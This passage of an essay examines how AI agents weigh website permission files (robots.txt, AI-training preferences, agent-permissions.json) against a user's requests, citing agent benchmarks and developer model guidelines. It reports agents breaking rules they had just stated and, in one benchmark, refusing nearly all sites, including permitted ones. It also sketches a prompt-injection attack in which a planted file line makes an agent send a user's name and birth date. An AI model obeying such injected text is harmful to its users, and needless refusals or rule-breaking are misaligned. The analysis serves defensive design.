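Listing the norms helped a lot in Goel and Gurevych's test, but writing down the rule helped little here. This is probably because an agent could leave the vet out of Nora's message and still finish its task, whereas the office agents had to give up their task to comply. A site's refusal usually puts an agent in the same position as the office agents. If the forum refuses training, the agent can't comply and also collect the posts for a custom model.

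The gap between stating a norm and following it has narrowed for some models. GLM 5.3 rarely broke a rule, and Claude Opus 4.7 leaked much less than most agents in scenarios designed to cause leaks. But researchers keep changing the tests, so the 25% from PrivacyLens and the rates from 2026 can't establish a trend. The evidence more strongly suggests that the gap persists in many recent models and widens when they act in live software or can't finish a task without breaking a rule. The newest models may do better than those in these studies.

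### What agents do when they see a robots.txt file

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) presented agents with robots.txt files. It asked six models to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. It counted 1,626 of these sites as prohibiting scraping, in robots.txt or in their terms of service, and the other 269 as not prohibiting it.

One of their items contains a purpose-limited permission. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to scrape the landing page of adobe.com and gave it links to the site's robots.txt and terms. Claude could use a web-fetching tool up to five times, and it fetched both links first. The robots.txt file prohibited, in ordinary English, automated access without permission, except "for the limited purpose of including content in publicly available search engines." The second link led to license terms for Adobe's stock images. Claude then declined to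 fetch the landing page, explaining that Adobe allowed automated access only for search indexing. The researchers scored this as compliance because the site prohibited scraping and Claude had fetched only the two policy pages.

A conventional crawler would have skipped this restriction because it isn't written as a robots.txt rule. The model's ability to read made it more compliant here than a program that follows the format exactly.

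With only the basic instruction, five of the six models almost never refused a prohibited site, and the sixth, Grok, refused 11% of the time. Compliance rose sharply when the researchers pasted the policies into the prompt. Claude then refused 83.6% of the prohibited sites and only 8.2% of the others. In a simulated version of the task without pasted policies, people refused 48.9% of the prohibited sites and 38.9% of the others, so they hardly distinguished between the two. A good model can apparently apply a written policy better than most people do, at least when the policy is in the prompt.

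Links helped much less. When it had a link, GPT-5.2 always fetched robots.txt and fetched the terms 82.8% of the time, but it complied in only 14.2% of cases. Some of the links were wrong, so in those cases the agent never received the terms it was supposed to follow. The link for Microsoft's terms led to a page about recycling, and the one for the US National Institutes of Health led to a page about congressional hearings.

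The scoring also makes agents look less obedient to robots.txt than they were. For 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites, only the terms prohibited scraping. In nearly 70% of the violations where an agent gave a reason, the agent had found that robots.txt allowed scraping and had disregarded the terms. Imperial and colleagues also counted a site as prohibited if its robots.txt disallowed a named AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. But the test agents identified themselves as AcademicResearchBot, so a rule for ClaudeBot didn't apply to them.

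More importantly for purpose-limited permissions, the researchers left out sites whose terms allowed scraping under conditions such as non-commercial use. They treated terms that allowed only search engines, or that refused AI training, as prohibiting scraping, so an agent that fetched one page from a site whose terms refused only training would have counted as breaking the rules. The instruction to "scrape" also gave no purpose, so an agent could not check one against the site's permission.

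Agents also respond to notices outside websites. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents log in to a server to check its free disk space. The server displayed a notice, partly in a machine-readable format, asking AI agents to leave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini always withdrew after receiving it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55% to 75% of runs, and an open Llama model mostly failed to respond to it. In a smaller trial, GPT-4o usually went ahead if its instructions said the server's owner had authorized the check. That may have been right, since owners can make exceptions to their own notices. The samples were small and the models are no longer current.

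No published experiment appears to have given an agent one of the newer AI preferences, such as `train-ai=n`, and recorded what it did. A useful test would give an agent the forum's file and the woman's three requests, to see whether it changes its behavior with the purpose or treats every restriction as a ban on visiting. The second is a real possibility, because when Imperial and colleagues told Claude to ignore a site's policies, it refused 99.7% of the prohibited sites but also 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition.

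### Following the wording or the intent

An agent with poor judgment has reason to follow a file's wording. How good its judgment must be before it can consider what the operator meant depends on how bad its mistakes would be. Suppose the wording of some files forbids 100 requests, but the operators would mind only 80 of them. The other 20 are like the request from the member who wants a summary of replies to her own question.

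An agent that follows the wording refuses all 100, so it makes 20 mistakes, all needless refusals. Another agent reads for intent and misjudges a share e of both kinds of request. It wrongly refuses 20e requests and wrongly carries out 80e. If a wrong action is c times as bad as a needless refusal, reading for intent does less harm when:

```
20e + 80ec < 20,   or   e < 1 / (1 + 4c)
```

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent can misjudge almost 20% of requests and still do better than it would by following the wording. If a wrong action is five times as bad as the other mistake, as it might be with medical stories, that limit falls below 5%. Nobody has measured the error rate e for this task. But in ScrapeBench, Claude went ahead on 16% of the sites labeled as prohibited even with the policies pasted into its prompt, although some of those labels are doubtful.

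The errors would probably also favor the user, since the agents in Unfinished-Bench mostly broke rules to advance the user's goal. For now, the evidence supports following a file's wording when it clearly prohibits the intended use.

Ordinary code could enforce some of these permissions without relying on the model's judgment. *Privacy Conductor* points out that if a model decides whether a flow of information is appropriate, its decisions will vary as much as it does. Code gives the same answer every time. A fetching tool could check robots.txt before it returns a page, so the model couldn't ignore a refusal. But code can't tell whether the user wants the page for a summary or for training, so the model would still have to classify the request.

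If the file doesn't cover the insurer's search, somebody has to judge whether the search fits the forum, and the agent may be the only one able to do so beforehand. An imperfect model is more useful here, because it could recognize an obvious misuse that a rule about search would allow. Its developer could make it more reliable by having it state, before it searches, who will receive the information and what the forum's members would expect.

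## How an agent should weigh a site's file against its user's request

The operator of the patient forum refuses to allow AI training on its posts, and a woman asks her agent to copy every post so that she can fine-tune a model. She and the company that developed the agent are among the agent's principals, the parties whose instructions it should follow. The forum's operator is not a principal, so it can't give the agent tasks, and it may not know that the agent has visited. But its wishes still matter, and so do those of the members who wrote the posts.

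A courier is in a similar position when he finds a note on a door asking him not to ring because a baby is asleep. He complies even though the person who wrote it isn't his boss, but he would ignore a request in the same note to fetch some milk.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025, version ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally defaults that context can override. Web pages, files and anything else a tool returns have "no authority by default", so a model should treat instructions in them as information.

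OpenAI makes an exception when the user has implicitly delegated authority. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature presumably wants the model to follow the project's README. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and point out the assumption. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe this as giving relevant tool outputs "implicit authority" when that fits what the user wants.

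This exception probably doesn't cover robots.txt. The woman hasn't delegated anything to the forum's operator and may never have heard of the file. But OpenAI also asks its models to consider third parties' likely preferences when they interpret a request, and to choose methods that cause those parties little disruption. Models must also respect creators' rights and must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is already online. This last rule is a good reason to refuse the insurer that wants to find claimants who skipped their medication, even though the operator allows search.

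Under the 2025 document, a model also must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and it should refuse a request only if OpenAI's ranked rules require it to. A restriction in a website's file is therefore not enough reason to refuse without a further ground, such as copyright law, creators' rights or the privacy of the people on the page.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revised spec names five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Honoring robots.txt could plausibly count as such a norm, at least for crawlers.

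The older rules are probably still a fair guide, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. One such case is when a site refuses something harmless that a user wants.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) separates instructions from interests more explicitly. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, as distinct from those whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. By that definition, the forum's operator can't instruct Claude, but its refusal is evidence of interests that Claude should consider.

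Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. But they think clear rules make sense when mistakes could do serious harm, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. All three conditions apply to bulk copying from the patient forum. The members' stories are hard to remove from a trained model, agents in tests have often broken rules they had just written down, and a user who wants the posts has a reason to argue. Even a developer who prefers judgment could reasonably give its agent a fixed rule here.

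### Files as commands and files as noise

Suppose an agent obeys permission files as it obeys its user. An attacker who gets into the forum's server adds a line requiring every agent to verify its user by sending her name and date of birth to a certain address, and the agent sends them. This is prompt injection. Attackers could also do this without breaking into a server, since anyone can set up a website and publish a file.

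OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* analyzes such attacks in terms of a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. A permission file would be an unusually convenient source because the attacker would know where agents look and that they look there first.

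Models are supposed to ignore such instructions, but they don't always. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026) describes a test by McCauley, Kan and Martin, published in July 2026, in which models still did not always follow the rule that users outrank tool outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports better resistance to direct attacks, but an attack through a permission file is indirect because the agent fetches the file containing the instructions.

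A developer could have the agent ignore anything on a website that is addressed to AI systems. That would stop the attack, but the agent would also ignore the forum's `train-ai=n`. The operator could then only block all agents, including the ones that members find useful.

Discarding the refusal would also be inconsistent. If a post says a drug made somebody dizzy, the agent treats that as information about the drug, and it can likewise treat the operator's refusal as information about what the operator wants. The rule against obeying web pages limits who may give the agent tasks, but it doesn't justify disregarding other people's wishes.

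### A file that can only narrow

The agent can avoid both mistakes if a file can remove actions from its plan but never add any:

```
what the agent may do  =  (what the request needs ∩ what the developer permits)
                          − what the site refuses
```

The symbol ∩ means "in both", and the minus sign removes whatever follows it. The attacker's demand for a date of birth has no effect, because the woman's request didn't require sending it to anyone. If the agent applies the rule correctly, even a malicious file can't make it do anything it wouldn't be free to do without the file. At worst, the agent does nothing on that site, which the site's owner could also ensure by blocking the agent.

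Some instructions that seem to add a task can be read as limits on the task the user already gave. Marro and colleagues give the example of a site that requires agents to add "_bot" to a username when they create an account. If the user has asked for an account, the agent can read this as a refusal of accounts without the suffix. But if a site requires agents to create an account before reading anything, the agent shouldn't create one without the user's agreement. It can ask the user whether she wants an account, or do without the page.

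The same test applies to links. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a web page contains an instruction for language models to end their answers with a "Read more" link to a supplied address. The model should leave the link out. An agent that summarizes a forum thread should still credit the forum by linking to the thread it read, rather than to an address supplied in such an instruction.

A site can also abuse refusals. A gym could forbid agents to click the button that cancels a membership, and a store could forbid them to open any product page except those of its sponsors. The store's file gives the agent no new task, but it still steers the shopper toward the sponsors' products. The agent can limit the damage by telling its user which actions or pages it skipped, so that she can cancel the membership herself or look at the other products.

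A site's file may restrict what the agent takes from the site and does there, but it must not control what the agent tells its user. If a drug seller's file forbids agents to mention side effects or compare prices elsewhere, the agent should ignore that part. It should also ignore any line that would weaken the developer's safety rules, whether the site words it as a command or a restriction.

### What agent-permissions.json adds

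Marro and colleagues designed agent-permissions.json for actions on a site, such as posting a reply, which the signals for search and training don't cover. The file is normally at a fixed address, /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, but a page can link to its own version, which replaces the general one. The file uses JSON, a data format that nearly every programming language supports.

Most of the file consists of resource rules, each with a verb, a selector, a yes or no, and optional modifiers. The verb is a kind of action, such as `read_content`, `click_element`, `follow_link` or `submit_form`. The selector picks out parts of a page in the notation web designers use for styling, so `#reply` means the element named "reply" and `.thread` means everything in the class "thread". Modifiers set conditions, such as a rate limit, a cap on simultaneous actions, set hours or a requirement that a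 person confirm the action.

Leaving out the metadata, the forum's file might look like this:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "read_content", "selector": ".thread", "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
      { "max_requests": 60, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#reply", "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": ".show-email", "allowed": false }
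],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Send private messages to members.",
    "exceptions": "MAY message the moderators." }
]
```

An agent may read up to 60 threads an hour and may post a reply once its user has confirmed it. It isn't allowed to click the button that reveals a member's email address. The last entry is an action guideline, which combines a standard word such as MUST NOT or SHOULD with a description in ordinary English. Guidelines are for behavior that a site can't tie to one button. For example, a member's agent could send unwanted messages in several ways, and the operator objects to all of them.

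The rate limit is high enough for a user who wants a link, since her agent opens only about a dozen threads. Copying the forum's 2,000 pages would take more than 33 hours instead of 33 minutes. But a user who wants to know how many members report dizziness would have to wait five hours for her agent to read the 300 relevant threads.

The rules have no field for a purpose. The forum can allow an agent to read 60 threads an hour, but it can't allow this for answering questions and forbid it for training. Marro and colleagues leave that to the IETF's preferences, which they see as a separate layer, so the forum needs both files. The rules also apply to every agent, so a site that lets accessibility auditors open its menus has to let other agents open them too. Marro and colleagues suggest that later versions could distinguish classes of users.

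A site can also list APIs, interfaces designed for software, that do the same job as its pages. Marro and colleagues want agents to prefer these because they are more efficient and easier to audit. They could also protect members. If the forum had an API that returned only the number of threads mentioning dizziness, an agent could give a rough answer without reading 300 people's stories. The agent should still treat a listed API as optional and check where it leads, because an attacker could list an address they control.

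### Rules in the browser and guidelines in the prompt

An agent framework can enforce resource rules outside the model. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that does this. When an agent tries to submit a form, the software that controls its browser first checks the site's file, which they call the manifest, and blocks the attempt if a rule forbids it. The model can't override this check, which is an advantage because the office agents in Unfinished-Bench often described a rule correctly and then broke it.

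The check depends on selectors that can go out of date, though. If the forum renames `#reply` to `#respond` in a redesign, the old rule no longer matches anything. If a button matches both a rule that allows a click and one that forbids it, following the stricter rule is safer. An agent that sends requests straight to the server, without a browser, never reaches the check.

No browser can mechanically enforce a guideline like "MUST NOT send private messages to members", so the library puts guidelines in the model's prompt. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee compliance and that a hostile site could use the guidelines for prompt injection. They recommend treating the whole manifest as untrusted, keeping its rules separate from the user's instructions, and limiting which parts can influence critical actions.

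A developer could go further and give the guidelines to a second model that has no tools and returns only a list of things the agent should not do on the site. An attacker who fooled this model could add false prohibitions but couldn't get the agent to send anything. The agent would miss some polite requests, such as one to use a particular greeting, but this seems a minor drawback.

Human confirmation has a different weakness, because users may stop reading requests that come too often. One sample rule in the paper requires confirmation before an agent follows any link. The woman would have to approve at least a dozen links to find one thread, and by the fifth she would probably have stopped reading the requests. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to approve trivial actions can train them to approve everything. A site should use this modifier only for actions with consequences, such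 as posting under somebody's name.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the manifest can't stop a malicious agent, and that people who run their own agents may turn the checks off. They also acknowledge that it suits shops, booking sites and government portals better than sites that depend on advertising, which lose money even when an agent complies. They hope widely used agent software will include the checks by default, so that ignoring a manifest becomes a deliberate choice. Developers would have a reason to include them if compliant agents met fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs.

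That incentive depends on whether websites can tell compliant agents from the rest, and many agents are still hard to identify. Few agents read manifests and few sites publish them, so neither developers nor site owners have much reason to start. To make manifests easier to write, Marro and colleagues built a tool that generates them from plain instructions, such as "don't let agents register an account".

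### A procedure for one request

An agent could handle a request involving somebody else's website as follows.

1. Identify the purposes. These include the user's purpose and whatever the agent knows about what its operator will do with the page afterwards.
2. Find the signals and read them with ordinary code where possible. For each purpose, the result is "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown". If the task involves clicking or posting, check for agent-permissions.json too.
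3. Resolve conflicts. A specific agreement with the site takes precedence over its file. Otherwise the stricter statement applies, and a permission in the file never removes anyone's legal rights.
4. If the result is "unknown", consider what the page's authors and the people it describes would expect, how much the agent would take, and whether anyone could undo a mistake.
5. Choose the least intrusive method that still does the job, such as the site's own search box, fewer pages, or a link instead of a copy.
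6. Tell the user about anything the agent declined or left out, and ask her before acting in a way that is hard to reverse or affects other people.
7. Record which file the agent read, when it read it, and what it decided.

Most requests would need very few of these steps. If the woman asks for a bread recipe, code can check the file in a fraction of a second, and the agent doesn't need to ask her anything. The later steps matter mainly when a site has refused something or a page is about people.

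OpenAI's 2025 document requires an agent and its user to share a clear scope of autonomy, which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Software should store this scope in a structured form, with fields for allowed tools and constraints on them. These constraints could include a refusal in a site's file. OpenAI also requires any agent that receives part of the work to operate under the same scope, so the refusal would apply to that agent too.

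The site could benefit from knowing the scope too. South and colleagues point out that limits on agents are usually one-sided, because a user can restrict her agent in a prompt without the website finding out. If the agent told the forum that it would use a thread for one answer and then delete it, the forum's operator could at least hold the agent's developer to that promise.

Users could settle some questions in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that let users set custom rules, with a separate check before an agent acts. The woman might set a rule that her agent always tell her when a site refuses AI. The check would also be a sensible place to look for a site's refusal, since it doesn't depend on the model remembering one.

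The three main positions on purpose-limited permissions disagree about steps 2, 3 and 4.

| Step | The agent honors the stated purpose | The agent is its user's tool | Important purposes can outweigh a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Find the signals | always | only for bulk copying, training or actions on the site | always |
| 3. "Disallowed" | stop, with rare exceptions based on context | stop only if the task goes beyond reading for the user | stop unless a narrow and important purpose justifies going on |
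| 4. "Unknown" | follow the norms of the people who share the information | go ahead | go ahead if the benefit outweighs the likely harm |

The disagreement about step 2 is the easiest to settle. Reading a file takes one small request, and the agent can usually reuse its copy for a day. Reading the file also doesn't commit the agent to obeying it. The user may want to know what the site refuses, if only to avoid losing her account. A developer who considers the agent a mere tool therefore has little reason not to have it read the file.

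The other steps are also less divisive than they appear in the table. Supporters of all three positions can accept that the agent should copy no more than it needs and be honest with its user. They disagree mostly about whether a clear refusal binds an agent that is only reading for one person.

### The woman's three requests

The forum's file allows search, refuses AI training and leaves everything else open. Running the woman's requests through the procedure gives these results.

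| Request | Honors the stated purpose | User's tool | Purposes can outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Link to a thread | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) Summary of a thread | yes, for a patient | yes | yes |
| (c) Copy of every post, for training | no | no, because this is more than reading | ask the operator first |

For (a), her purpose is to find a thread about her new drug's side effects. An agent that reads a dozen threads may or may not be doing "search" in the IETF's sense, so the result in step 2 is either "allowed" or "unknown". Which one it is makes no practical difference, because she will end up reading the forum, as the operator wanted. The agent should try the forum's own search box first, open only promising threads, and delete its copies once it has given her the link.

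For (b), the file leaves the result "unknown". The agent should write the summary without asking the woman any questions, because the risk is small and she has already made clear what she wants. It should link to the thread so that she can check the summary and perhaps join the discussion. It can also leave out nicknames, home towns and other details that don't help her learn about the drug. If the agent knows that its operator trains on conversations, it also has to consider training, a purpose the forum has refused. The operator should then keep the thread and the summary out of training, and the agent should still answer the woman.

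For (c), the agent should not collect the posts, because the result is clearly "disallowed" and the collection would be full of other people's medical stories. The agent should explain this and offer to help her write to the operator. In the meantime, it can answer her questions from individual threads, which may be all she wanted the model for.

If the operator agrees, the agent can go ahead on whatever terms they set. The operator might ask members first and leave out those who object. If the operator says no, the agent should not start again at 20 pages a day, because the operator has refused to let it copy the forum at any speed.

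She may answer that it is her laptop and her decision. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". Her treatment is within her purview, but other patients' stories aren't hers to give to a model. A defender of the tool view could object that the agent is overruling an adult about something she could legally do by hand, at least in some countries. This is a fair objection, but the agent only declines to do weeks of copying for her in half an hour. She can still do it by hand, and the agent shouldn't report her or interfere if she does.

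Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an agent would also need a better reason to refuse than the operator's file. The rule on private and sensitive information would probably provide one. For a site of bread recipes, the agent would have to rely on creators' rights or copyright law, and refusing to help one person train a model for her own kitchen would be much harder to defend.

### If the forum also refused AI Use

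The positions lead to different actions if the operator adds `ai-use=n` to the forum's file. The request for a summary is then "disallowed" if the agent fetches the thread by itself. A supporter of the tool view would have the agent write the summary anyway, since the woman is allowed to read the thread. Someone who weighs purposes would probably do the same for a patient who needs to understand her medication. Someone who honors the stated purpose would normally have the agent stop.

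The agent can often avoid this dispute at step 5 by telling her about the refusal, giving her the link and offering to summarize the thread if she pastes in the text. AI Use excludes text that a user pastes in, so the agent would follow the operator's stated preference. The forum gets a human visitor, and she loses about a minute. This is more than a trick, because she has seen the forum and chosen the thread herself, and an agent that needs her to paste in each thread can't quietly work through hundreds of them.

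Some people find even a minute of copying and pasting difficult. If a user is blind, or too ill to work through a page of forty replies, the agent should fetch the thread, give her its contents in a form she can use, and keep no copy. She shouldn't have to prove her condition. If she is lying, the forum has lost very little, while demanding proof would shut out many of the people the forum exists to help.
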